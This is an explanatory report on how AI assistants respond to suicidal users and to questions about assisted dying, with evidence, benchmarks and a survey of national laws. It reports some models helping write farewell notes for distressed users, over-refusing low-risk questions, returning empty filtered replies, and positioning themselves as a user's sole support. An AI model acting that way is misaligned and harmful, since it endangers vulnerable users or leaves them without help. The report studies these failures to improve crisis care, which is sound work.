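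The assistant needs to know how soon the student might act and whether he has the means. It can ask "Have you done anything to hurt yourself today?", then "Are you thinking of doing it tonight?" and "Is what you would use near you?" If he has already swallowed something, he needs an ambulance, and giving him a helpline number would only delay treatment.

An assistant can use his answers to decide what to do next, but not to predict whether he will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of a hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians can't make that prediction either, so an assistant shouldn't label the student "low risk" and become less careful.

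### Withholding methods and moving them out of reach

The evidence on naming suicide methods comes mainly from studies of news coverage. In 2020 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of suicides following newspaper and broadcast reports of celebrity suicides. Suicides rose by about 13 per cent after the reports, and deaths by the same method rose by about 30 per cent when the reports named it. These are correlations, but the match between the method reported and the method used is hard to explain by chance.

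Under WHO's safe-messaging guidance for the media, which follows from such findings, journalists should leave out the method and location, avoid romanticising the death or giving it a single cause, say where to find help, and report on people who came through a crisis. An assistant writes for one reader at a time, who may be choosing a method during the conversation, so it should not give doses, compare the lethality of methods or correct a plan. It can still tell a public health student how many people die from pesticides.

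Older assistants sometimes answered dangerous questions about suicide but held back on safer ones. Researchers had 13 clinicians rate the danger of answering each of 30 questions about suicide, then put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78 per cent of the time but was reluctant to answer low-risk ones, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online.

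Newer models do much better. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems arose mostly when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped write a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most did so even when the user's distress was apparent.

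Helping someone write a farewell letter doesn't give them a means of suicide, and a man with terminal cancer may have good reason to write one. The assistant can ask who will read the letter and when. If the answer is "my parents, tomorrow", it should set the letter aside and ask whether the person is thinking of killing themselves tonight.

The assistant can also help the person put dangerous things out of reach. Sri Lanka banned its most toxic pesticides in stages, and its suicide rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015. Other things changed over those years, but the fall came largely from fewer pesticide deaths. The danger may be pesticide in a farm shed in Punjab, a gun in Texas or medicine in a London bathroom. The assistant can ask "Could someone else keep it for you tonight?" without discussing how dangerous it is.

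### Reaching another person

Some of the best evidence for human contact comes from outside rich countries. Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) reported a trial of 1,867 people who had been taken to hospitals in Brazil, China, India, Iran and Sri Lanka after a suicide attempt. One group received usual care, and the other also received an hour of information and nine follow-up calls or visits over 18 months. By the end, 2.2 per cent of the first group had died by suicide, compared with 0.2 per cent of the second. Health workers made the calls and visits, and nobody has shown that messages from an assistant would have the same effect.

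An assistant may be the only one a person has told about their suicidal thoughts. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 and had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. An assistant in that position can make it easier for the person to tell someone else, for instance by offering to help write a two-line message to a friend.

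ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is meant to automatically connect a person at risk with someone they trust. OpenAI first tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Staff aim to finish their review within an hour, and any notice they send leaves out what the user wrote. But the contact must have accepted an invitation beforehand, so the feature is little help to someone who first discovers it during a crisis. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) also reports that a person in distress may find it difficult to set up.

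### Offering a service that works

The evidence for helplines is weaker than the evidence for follow-up. Gould and colleagues reported in 2007 that suicidal callers to American helplines were less intent on dying by the end of the call, but the study had no comparison group, and some callers might have improved anyway. A helpline is still a sensible referral because, if the number works, it puts the person in touch with a trained human within minutes.

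In August 2025 OpenAI said it directed Americans to 988, Britons to the Samaritans and everyone else to findahelpline.com. The student in Seoul would have had to search that directory himself for South Korea's suicide prevention line, 109. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT offers localised helplines. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart, a reporter based in London, describes telling several chatbots that he was struggling and considering self-harm. Major ones had trouble giving suitable numbers.

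A crisis banner may fail to appear. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app maker, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases describing suicidal thoughts. The assistant should therefore name a crisis service in its own reply, even when a banner is likely to appear. One crisis line that is open now and offers support in the user's language is better than a list of ten. The assistant should then ask whether the person is willing to call, and raise the question again in its next message.

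### Staying in the conversation

Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm. But models become less reliable as conversations grow longer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages with a clear risk, and in 86 per cent of scenarios with several turns. Its failure rate was ten times as high in the longer test, although the scenarios also differed. On that test, Sonnet 4.5 scored 78 per cent and the older Opus 4.1 scored 56 per cent.

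Anthropic also took real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly and had newer models continue them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent. This tests whether a model can recover from mistakes that look like its own, which matters when a user has spent hours in one chat. Anthropic does not say which languages any of these tests used.

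Signs of danger can also be spread across several chats, as when someone describes despair on Monday and asks about medicine doses on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that let ChatGPT consider earlier warning signs for a limited time. OpenAI reports that these summaries and new training together improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50 per cent in long chats and by 39 per cent across separate ones. OpenAI left out the starting rates, so these gains are hard to interpret. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, or from 60 to 90.

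### How well current models carry out the steps

The most detailed test of the whole reply, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), is in English only. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for its 718 conversations. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist of 6 to 20 items and a clinician revised it. Items are weighted by importance, so a reply that meets items weighted 20 and 10 but misses another weighted 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Three language models mark the replies, and they agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

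The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 per cent, and the median was 71.4. Models did well at avoiding moralising (median 98.2 per cent) and harmful content (94.5). They did worse at giving active help, with medians of 70.3 per cent for providing useful resources and 46.0 for de-escalation, meaning efforts to calm the crisis. Average scores were similar whether the user was planning to harm themselves (70.0 per cent) or already doing so (71.9).

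In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinician wanted. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these cases and found that 94.5 per cent still offered some route to human help. If that sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2 per cent of all such conversations (0.353 × 0.055). Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. In about a fifth of the multi-turn cases, the model had offered help earlier but left it out of its last reply.

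Models may not rate replies with these omissions as worse. When the researchers showed a model its own reply beside one that met a missed item, it usually preferred its own, even though it could tell which reply met the item after reading the item's wording. A clinician might sometimes agree with the model, because a reply that lists every resource can overwhelm a frightened person. Longer replies also tend to score higher on the test. Muse Spark's replies had a median of 747 words, against 320 for the field, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

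Because of its filter, one model returned an empty reply in 34.2 per cent of conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning a suicide. A simple test that rewards refusal would have counted the empty replies as safe, even though they left agitated users without a response.

Models also generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared five models on 2,046 inputs and concluded that safety engineering affected the reliability of crisis replies more than a model's size or openness did. A smaller or open model is therefore not necessarily worse for someone in crisis if its developer has done that work.

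Scores also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of GPT-5's suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's rules rose from 77 to 91 per cent after an update in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a smaller rise, from 0.874 to 0.933, on a test of messages expressing an intention to self-harm.

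A newer model can respond worse than the one before it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 generation had regressed in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing its own app's system prompt, and said it would work on training for later models. A business that builds on the bare model does not get that prompt, so it has to write and test its own. However, Transluce found that, apart from banners, consumer apps were not generally safer than the same developers' models used without the apps. Anyone evaluating an assistant needs to test the product that people use.

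DistressBench cannot show whether the Korean student gets a good reply. Its resource items assume American services, so a model could score well on it and still refer him to 988, the US crisis line. Rein and colleagues make no claim about other countries.

### When the usual advice fails

ThroughLine's helpline network covers more than 170 countries, but some countries are missing, and a listed line may close at night or answer only in the capital's main language. Where there is no usable line, the assistant can help the person write a safety plan, which they can do at any hour and in any country. The plan is a short list of the person's warning signs, things that calm them, people to contact, places that offer professional help, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 American patients in 2018. Those who made such a plan in an emergency department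 and then received follow-up calls had 45 per cent fewer episodes of suicidal behaviour over six months than patients at other hospitals. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the calls may account for some of the benefit.

Calling the police can make matters worse. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that "active rescue", in which a helpline sends emergency services, can be dangerous for minorities whom the police are more likely to hurt. Others avoid helplines because they fear a hospital will hold them against their will. If a person asks whether a helpline might send someone, the assistant should not promise that it won't. It should prefer an ambulance number to a police number where the two are separate, and suggest either one only when the danger is immediate.

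An assistant that advises someone to talk to their family is assuming that the family is safe. Suppose a young woman writes that her brothers have read her messages and that she would rather die than face them. If the assistant tells her to wake a relative, it may send her to the people she fears. It should first ask "Is there anyone it would be dangerous to tell?" and then help her think of a teacher, a neighbour or a shelter she could contact.

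Automatic alerts carry the same risk. ChatGPT can notify parents of signs of acute distress if they have linked their account to their teenager's. If a boy is suicidal because his father beats him, the alert may go to the father. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources for users under 18. The teenager is usually the best judge of whom to trust, so reviewers should look for signs of abuse before they alert a parent.

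### Where attempting suicide is a crime

In 2023, WHO counted at least 23 countries where attempting suicide was a crime. Counts differ because some countries have no specific law against it but may punish an attempt under religious law. A 2016 review by Mishara and Weisstub listed 25 countries with a specific law and another 20 where people could face punishment under Islamic law.

The number of countries that criminalise attempted suicide has been falling. Pakistan and Guyana repealed their laws in 2022, and Ghana and Malaysia followed in 2023. India's new criminal code, in force since July 2024, dropped the general offence but kept one for attempts meant to pressure a public official. Kenya's High Court struck down the country's law in January 2025. Any list in a model's training data is therefore likely to be out of date, so the assistant should look up a country's law before describing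 it.

The evidence does not support the claim, made by supporters of these laws, that the threat of punishment discourages attempts. In 2022, Wu and colleagues compared 171 countries and found slightly higher suicide rates among women where suicide was a crime. This comparison can't prove that the laws cause deaths, because the countries also differ in poverty, religion and health care. But concealment is unlikely to explain the higher rates, because families have more reason to hide a suicide where it is a crime, which would make the recorded rates there too low.

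Where attempting suicide is a crime, the assistant should not open with a warning about prison, because someone who has just taken poison may then stay at home instead of going to hospital. If the person asks whether a hospital will report them, the assistant should truthfully explain what it knows about the law and what it does not, and add that some poisons kill days after the person begins to feel better. The legal risk is real, but the person needs treatment before legal advice. When there is no immediate danger, the assistant can suggest a listening service or a doctor the person trusts, and mention that saved chats may not be private.

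### Laws that prescribe a crisis response

By October 2026, according to Moen, three American states had written laws on what a chatbot must do in a crisis. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots but defines them broadly enough that it may cover general assistants. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year, without personal details. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a referral to a service such as 988.

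An operator can meet the minimum in both laws by showing a banner. Neither law requires the assistant to ask about a plan, check that the person has called, or stay in the conversation, and California's annual count measures referrals, not whether anyone reached help. A developer that aimed only to comply could show more banners without fixing the weaknesses that DistressBench found.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would require a human operator to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The company would also have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would guarantee that a person is involved during the crisis, which no American law does. But the company would have to know who the user was and whom to call, and the user might be afraid of that person. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact is voluntary and would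 not satisfy such a rule. A developer entering the Chinese market should work from the text now in force, since regulators often change drafts.

### One conversation in Seoul and Dhaka

Suppose a student in Dhaka sends the same message in Bengali and also confirms that he means dead. Section 309 of Bangladesh's Penal Code, which dates from British rule, allows up to a year in prison for attempted suicide. South Korea has no such offence. The table shows what the assistant would do for each student.

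| Step | Same in both cities | Seoul | Dhaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | "I'm glad you told me. How long have you been carrying this?" | Respectful Korean verb endings | The respectful Bengali word for "you" |
| Ask about danger | "Have you hurt yourself today? Are you thinking of doing it tonight?" | No change | No change |
| Methods | Gives no information about them, and asks him to put anything dangerous out of reach | Depends on what he has nearby | Depends on what he has nearby |
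| Human contact | "Who could be with you tonight? Is there anyone it would be dangerous to tell?" | Perhaps a friend or university counsellor | Someone who will neither punish nor report him |
| Local service | One number that is open now | 109, at any hour | The listening line Kaan Pete Roi, after checking its hours |
| If he has taken something | "You need medical care now, even if you feel well" | 119 for an ambulance | The nearest hospital if someone can take him at once, otherwise 999, which the police run |
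| The law | Answers truthfully if he asks | An attempt is not a crime | An attempt is a crime, and he still needs treatment |
| Stay | "I'm still here. Has your friend answered?" | No change | No change |

If either student refuses to call anyone, the assistant can ask what worries him about calling. The student in Seoul may say that his parents would see the phone bill, and the student in Dhaka may be afraid of the police. The assistant can then suggest an option that addresses his fear, such as a text service, a friend's phone or a doctor he already knows. It should not repeat the number in every message, since he has already read it and may take the repetition as a sign that nobody is listening. If he still says no, the assistant can ask him to do one smaller thing now, such as giving the tablets to his roommate, and then ask whether he has done it.

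## Answering questions about assisted dying

The patient in Utrecht who asks how to request euthanasia and the student in Seoul are both talking about ending their lives, but the crisis steps that may save the student would not answer the patient's question. *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* (Corbet and Petrequin, 2026) cites estimates that assisted dying is available to around 300 million people, less than 4 per cent of the world's population. Most people who ask whether they can have an assisted death in their own country therefore need to be told that they can't. The rest need to know the conditions, which differ considerably between countries.

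### The law in late 2026

In the table, "mental illness alone" refers to people who have no other qualifying condition.

| Place | Who qualifies | Mental illness alone | Who gives the substance | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | People with unbearable suffering and no prospect of improvement, dying or not | Can qualify | Usually a doctor, sometimes the patient | An independent doctor sees the patient, and a committee reviews every reported case |
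| Belgium | People with constant, unbearable suffering from an incurable condition, dying or not | Adults can qualify | A doctor | A second doctor, plus a third and a month's wait if death is not near |
| Canada | Adults with an incurable condition, advanced decline and intolerable suffering, dying or not | Not before 17 March 2027, under a 2024 law | A doctor or nurse practitioner, rarely the patient | Two assessors, and at least 90 days of assessment if death is not foreseeable |
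| Switzerland | No list of conditions in statute, but the person must be able to decide | Possible after a thorough psychiatric report | The patient | The helper must have no selfish motive, and the authorities investigate each death |
| Queensland, Australia | Adults with intolerable suffering who are expected to die within 12 months | Does not qualify | The patient or a practitioner | Two doctors, and three requests over at least nine days |
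| Oregon, United States | Adults expected to die within six months | Does not qualify | The patient | Two doctors, two spoken requests and a written one, normally over 15 days |
| Uruguay | Adults with an incurable condition that is terminal or causes unbearable suffering, and a worsening quality of life | Not a separate ground, and the patient must be mentally fit | A doctor | A second doctor, and a written request before two witnesses |
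| France (not yet available) | Adults with a life-threatening, incurable illness, advanced or terminal, that causes suffering | Does not qualify | The patient, or a doctor or nurse if the patient is physically unable | A doctor decides after consulting other professionals, and the patient then reflects for at least two days |
| England and Wales | Nobody | Does not qualify | Nobody | Helping a suicide carries up to 14 years in prison |
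| Ireland and Bangladesh | Nobody | Does not qualify | Nobody | Helping a suicide carries up to 14 years in Ireland and 10 in Bangladesh |

The Dutch and Belgian assisted-dying laws have been in force since 2002 and cover some minors. Oregon's voters approved its law in 1994. Canada legalised the practice in 2016 and widened it in 2021, Queensland legislated in 2021, and Uruguay did so in 2025. Switzerland never passed an assisted-dying law, but under its criminal code, helping with a suicide is a crime only if the helper's motive is selfish.

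The laws differ most over whether a person must be dying. A woman in Oregon with five months to live can qualify without suffering, but a Dutch doctor would have to be convinced that her suffering was unbearable. A man facing decades of untreatable pain might qualify in the Netherlands but not in Oregon. An assistant that described "the usual criteria" for euthanasia would mislead one of them.

France combines the two tests. The final text of its law, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026), requires suffering that resists treatment, or that the patient finds unbearable after choosing to refuse or stop treatment. The patient must ask a doctor in person, not by video. The doctor must explain the treatments and palliative care available, offer a referral to a psychologist or psychiatrist, and consult a panel that includes a specialist not treating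 the patient. A decision is due within 15 days of the formal request. If more than three months then pass, the doctor checks again that the choice is free and informed.

Nobody can use France's assisted dying procedure yet. The law took effect in August but depends on decrees the government has yet to publish, according to *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026), a summary by AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. The health minister has confirmed that the procedure will start in January 2027, according to AFP's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur* (2026). Dervieux (2026), in *Droit à l’aide à mourir, mode d’emploi*, noted on 24 November that the implementing decree had not come out. Robillard (2026), in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, reports that the decree on the procedure was still a draft on 2 December. A model trained on older text would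 tell a patient in Lyon that assisted dying is illegal, while one that found only the August law might tell her to apply today.

An assistant could make a similar mistake about Britain. The House of Commons rejected a bill for England and Wales by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to *Assisted Dying Bill narrowly fails* (2026) by Humanists UK, which campaigned for the bill. An earlier attempt had run out of time after members of the House of Lords tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). The bill would have covered people expected to die within six months and required two doctors, a review panel and normally a 14-day wait (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). An assistant that searches the web may find the bill's text on UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) and present those proposals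 as law. It may also find ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026), written before the result, and report that the decision is still to come. Scotland has its own criminal law, under which a person who helps with a suicide may face a homicide charge.

Patients still have some choices where assisted dying is illegal. In India, euthanasia by lethal injection is a crime, but the Supreme Court recognised in 2018 that people may refuse life-prolonging treatment, including by advance directive. An assistant that answers only "it is illegal" may leave a patient believing he must accept every treatment a hospital offers.

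### The arguments

Many supporters start from autonomy, the idea that people should control their own lives, including how they die. Humanists UK's *Assisted dying* (2021) calls the decision a matter of individual choice and dignity. Nugent adds that having the option can help people who never use it. His wife Anne, who had cancer, made plans to end her life if she needed to, and he writes that her quality of life soared before she died naturally. This is one husband's account, but roughly a third of Oregon patients who are prescribed life-ending medication do not take it.

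Relief of suffering is a separate argument from autonomy, and the two do not always support the same law. If autonomy were enough, a healthy adult who was tired of life should qualify, and if suffering were enough, a doctor might end the life of someone who had never asked to die. Critics conclude that the usual criteria are an unstable compromise that courts and campaigners will keep widening. Supporters reply that medicine ordinarily requires both a willing patient and a good medical reason, which is why surgeons are not expected to amputate a healthy leg on request. This reply is fair, but it does not settle how bad suffering must be, and legislators disagree about that, as the table shows.

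In some traditions the decision does not belong to the patient alone. The Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that people receive their bodies from their parents and must not damage them. But the Confucian philosopher Mencius wrote that he valued doing right above staying alive. A modern Confucian could use that passage to argue that survival is not the highest good, although Mencius was writing about duty, not relief from pain.

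Opponents who believe in the sanctity of life hold that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong even when the person asks. Catholic teaching treats life as a gift from God, and many Muslims describe it as a trust. Both traditions allow patients to refuse some burdensome treatments and to take pain relief that is not meant to kill. Buddhists differ on how to balance the precept against killing with the duty of compassion. In *Euthanasie : le Conseil constitutionnel pusillanime*, Delsol (2026) contends that the French law on assisted dying undermines the foundations of "our civilisation".

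Supporters reply that a law permitting assisted dying does not make any believer use it, but this does not address the objections of doctors, pharmacists or religious hospitals whose help the law requires. French doctors and nurses may refuse to take part if they name willing colleagues. When the Constitutional Council upheld the law, it added that pharmacists may also refuse, and that a private institution may bar the procedure from its premises if the procedure clearly conflicts with its mission and other institutions nearby can meet the need. AP-HP describes the ruling in its *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) and in its summary of the law.

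Disabled people's organisations often object that people cannot choose freely when they lack care. In March 2025 the United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to stop offering assisted dying to people who are not near death. More than four in ten of the patients who died under Oregon's law in 2023 had told their doctors that they worried about being a burden, the word the student in Seoul uses. The objection may be even stronger where families pay for treatment themselves, because a sick father may feel that each month he lives spends the money for his children's schooling.

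In 2007, Battin and colleagues looked for such pressure in Dutch and Oregon data and found no higher rate of assisted dying among poor, uninsured or physically disabled people than in the wider population. That counts against the fear that these groups would die in disproportionate numbers, but official records cannot show what a relative said at home, and the study predates Canada's law. Supporters also point out that the same pressures can lead someone to refuse dialysis, which doctors allow. Under the French draft decree that Robillard describes, the procedure ends if a patient wants palliative care and cannot get it. This would prevent a death caused by a shortage of care, but it could also leave the patient with neither palliative care nor an assisted death.

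The last argument is that when a society tells one person that death is a reasonable answer to suffering, others will hear it too. Many supporters respond that a dying patient is choosing how to die, not whether to. That reply fits Oregon's law but not the Dutch law, under which a physically healthy person may qualify. Jones and Paton compared American states in 2015 and found that legalisation was associated with a 6.3 per cent rise in total suicides, including assisted deaths, and no significant reduction in other suicides. Their results undercut the hope that legal help prevents earlier, lonelier deaths, but do not establish that it encourages suicide among people who don't qualify.

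### Five requests that an assistant should separate

People who mention assisted dying may want different things. Of the requests below, only the one for a method calls for refusal in every country.

If someone asks what the law is, the assistant should give the conditions, the place and the date, and point to an official source. It should not require a reason for the question, and it should not add a helpline number unless something besides the question suggests danger. In France, a patient's right to care includes information about assisted dying in a form that everyone can understand. That duty falls on the health system, not on software companies, but a French user would still find a blanket refusal odd.

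An assistant can also discuss the ethics of assisted dying, neutrally by default or by arguing one side if a user asks for help with a debate. Arguing that euthanasia should be legal is different from arguing that a particular person should die. If a depressed man asks the assistant to convince him that his life is not worth continuing, he is asking for encouragement to die, and the assistant should decline and ask whether he is safe.

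An assistant can probably help an eligible patient most by preparing him for a doctor's appointment. It can help him describe what has become unbearable, list the treatments he has tried, and write down questions about palliative care, timing and his right to change his mind. *PreCare* (2025) describes an AI assistant for advance care planning, in which people record their wishes about future treatment. Tests with 38 users suggested that it could help them examine their values and learn about their options, though this does not show that it would work for assisted dying. If a patient asks "What do I have to tell the doctor so she says yes?", the assistant can explain the criteria and help him describe his condition truthfully, but it should not tell him what to say to pass the assessment, invent symptoms or help him hide depression.

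The assistant can also lawfully answer questions about going abroad for an assisted death. Corbet and Petrequin report that many French people have travelled to neighbouring countries for one. Some Swiss organisations accept foreigners, and Oregon dropped its residency requirement in 2023. France will require citizenship or stable residence, and Canada requires eligibility for its public health services. The assistant should explain that a foreign organisation will make its own assessment, and that relatives who help may take a legal risk. A husband in Manchester who books his wife's flight to Zurich could in theory face prosecution, although prosecutors consider whether he acted out of compassion. The assistant should leave her booking and application to people who can meet her.

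The assistant should refuse to help someone find a seller who will post a lethal drug without an assessment, because that is a request for a method, not for a route abroad in this sense. It should also refuse requests for doses or comparisons of lethality. Refusal takes little away from an eligible patient in France, where the national health authority defines the substances, a hospital pharmacy prepares them, and the pharmacy hands them to a doctor or nurse, who stays in the room and returns whatever is left. An Oregon patient may take the medicine home, but can ask a pharmacist questions about it. An AI assistant has not examined the person, cannot check who is typing and cannot step in if something goes wrong.

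The refusal disadvantages a dying person in a country that bans assisted dying, because no clinician there will lawfully provide what the assistant withholds. Some people in this position will reasonably resent that. But the assistant cannot reliably tell them from a frightened student who has copied the same story, and giving the student what they ask for could be fatal.

### Stopping eating and drinking

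Some patients ask about voluntarily stopping eating and drinking, in which a person who can make her own decisions refuses food and fluids in order to die sooner. This differs from the loss of appetite that often occurs naturally near death. It requires no prescription, and a doctor generally may not force-feed a competent adult, so patients sometimes consider it where assisted dying is unavailable. Dutch medical guidance treats looking after such patients as ordinary care. In a 2003 survey by Ganzini and colleagues, a third of the Oregon hospice nurses who replied had cared for someone who did this, and they rated most of the deaths as good.

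Those patients had hospice nurses. Without such care, thirst and confusion can frighten the patient and the family. The assistant can explain what the term means, say that the law is unclear in many countries, and urge a seriously ill patient to raise it with her palliative team before she changes anything. It should not guide her through the process. If the person has an eating disorder, is depressed or has no serious physical illness, the assistant should respond as it would to any other plan for suicide. Religious fasting to death raises further questions about belief and community.

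### When a rule against self-harm meets a lawful procedure

OpenAI's root-level rule against enabling self-harm, read literally, might forbid telling the patient in Utrecht how to apply for euthanasia, since he intends to die and the information would help him do so. Neither OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution for Claude appears to contain an explicit exception for lawful assisted dying. The Spec has an example about whether euthanasia should be legal, but it does not settle whether a model may help someone request it.

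OpenAI limits how far ChatGPT can be localized, with an exception for legal requirements. A Dutch version could not easily rely on that exception, because Dutch law permits euthanasia but does not require a software company to help anyone apply for it.

Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and to care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Where a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, the constitution generally favours that person's autonomy. Claude is therefore likely, but not certain, to give the Dutch patient a useful answer. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, so Claude may be stricter or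 looser in practice than the constitution suggests.

A rule against suicide content can also cover lawful assisted dying unless it includes an explicit exception, as happened in Australia. Federal law there makes it a crime to use a phone or the internet to incite suicide or to promote or explain a method. Although Queensland's assisted-dying law states that a death under it is not suicide, the Federal Court ruled in 2023 that "suicide" in the federal law includes assisted dying, so a doctor who discussed some parts of a lawful procedure by video risked prosecution. A model with a broad self-harm rule could make a similar mistake by treating questions about lawful assisted dying as questions about suicide. Anyone offering an assistant in Australia would also need legal advice on what it may tell patients online.

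A developer could resolve the conflict with a short policy. Explaining a lawful procedure in which clinicians assess the person, or helping someone speak to those clinicians, would not count as enabling self-harm. Recommending death, supplying a method or helping someone deceive an assessor would still count, wherever the person lives. A suicidal person could write "assisted dying" to get past the safeguards, so the exception should change only what the assistant may explain, not its duty to ask about danger. A dying patient can also be in immediate danger, so when a message is ambiguous, the assistant should ask, "Are you asking about the medical procedure, or are you thinking of ending your life yourself?"

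### What tests of models can and cannot tell a developer

The available studies address this subject indirectly. *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* (2023) used 72 reports from the Dutch committees that review euthanasia. The researchers trained models to classify the cases by the criteria in Dutch law. They also asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 questions such as whether everyone in a report agreed that euthanasia was justified. The study examined how AI might assess cases after the fact, not how it should reply to a patient.

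Research on end-of-life care gives some reason for caution. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with 100 direct questions and 84 paired scenarios designed to reveal whether answers changed with a patient's identity. A substantial proportion of the answers contained bias related to ethnicity, age or diagnosis, which affected advice on pain and access to care. If newer models keep any of that bias, a patient could get a poorer account of palliative care while deciding whether to ask for death. *Performance of Three Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agents in Defining End-of-Life Care Terms* (2025) reports an average accuracy as high as 9 out of 10 when six physicians scored how well ChatGPT, Bard and Bing defined terms such as "terminally ill" and "actively dying", but defining a term is much simpler than applying a country's law.

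Chatbots may also answer inconsistently. In the study of three chatbots, researchers asked each one the same 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Euronews (2025) reports that the chatbots matched expert judgement on the safest and most dangerous questions but varied widely on those in between. A patient's question about assisted dying probably falls in that middle range.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared models with moral surveys but did not test replies to patients. None of these studies sent the same patient's request to current assistants in Dutch, English and Bengali, so developers have no good reason to assume that the answers would be equally accurate or careful.

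### The same request in three countries

Suppose three people write, each in their own language, "I want to die. How do I get a doctor to help me?"

The first person is a 71-year-old woman in Halifax, Canada, with advanced pancreatic cancer. The assistant asks whether she means the medical procedure and whether she feels safe tonight. If the answer to both is yes, it explains that she can ask her doctor, a nurse practitioner or the provincial service, and that she will need a written request, an independent witness and two assessors. Because her death is foreseeable, the law sets no minimum wait. She may also be able to consent in advance in case she loses the capacity to confirm her consent on the day. The assistant then asks what troubles her most now. If it is pain at night, the assistant advises her to tell her palliative team today, whatever she decides about assisted dying.

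The second is a woman of 25 in Groningen who has been depressed since she was 16. Dutch law does not exclude her, and if she asks, the assistant should not tell her otherwise. But it should first find out whether she is in danger now, and if she is, follow the same steps as for the student in Seoul and offer the Dutch crisis line, 113. Once she is safe, it can explain that a doctor would have to agree that no reasonable alternative remains, that professional guidance calls for an independent psychiatrist, and that the process usually takes a long time, but it should not predict the outcome.

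In a 2025 study, Schweren and colleagues examined 397 requests for assisted dying from Dutch people under 24. Applicants withdrew 47 per cent of the requests and the clinic rejected 45 per cent. Twelve ended in an assisted death, and 17 ended because the applicant died by suicide. Opponents may conclude that the procedure keeps young people focused on death, while supporters may conclude that the system failed to help these people in time. The figures don't establish which view is right, but they show that applicants can still be at risk of suicide while a request is pending.

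If she refuses to call 113, the assistant should keep encouraging her to get help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots replied in nearly the same way when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts but differed widely once the user declined help. Those that stopped suggesting outside help soonest tended to offer themselves as the user's source of support, and newer versions persisted less than older ones. The assistant could ask what went wrong with earlier treatment and offer to help her write to her psychiatrist tonight.

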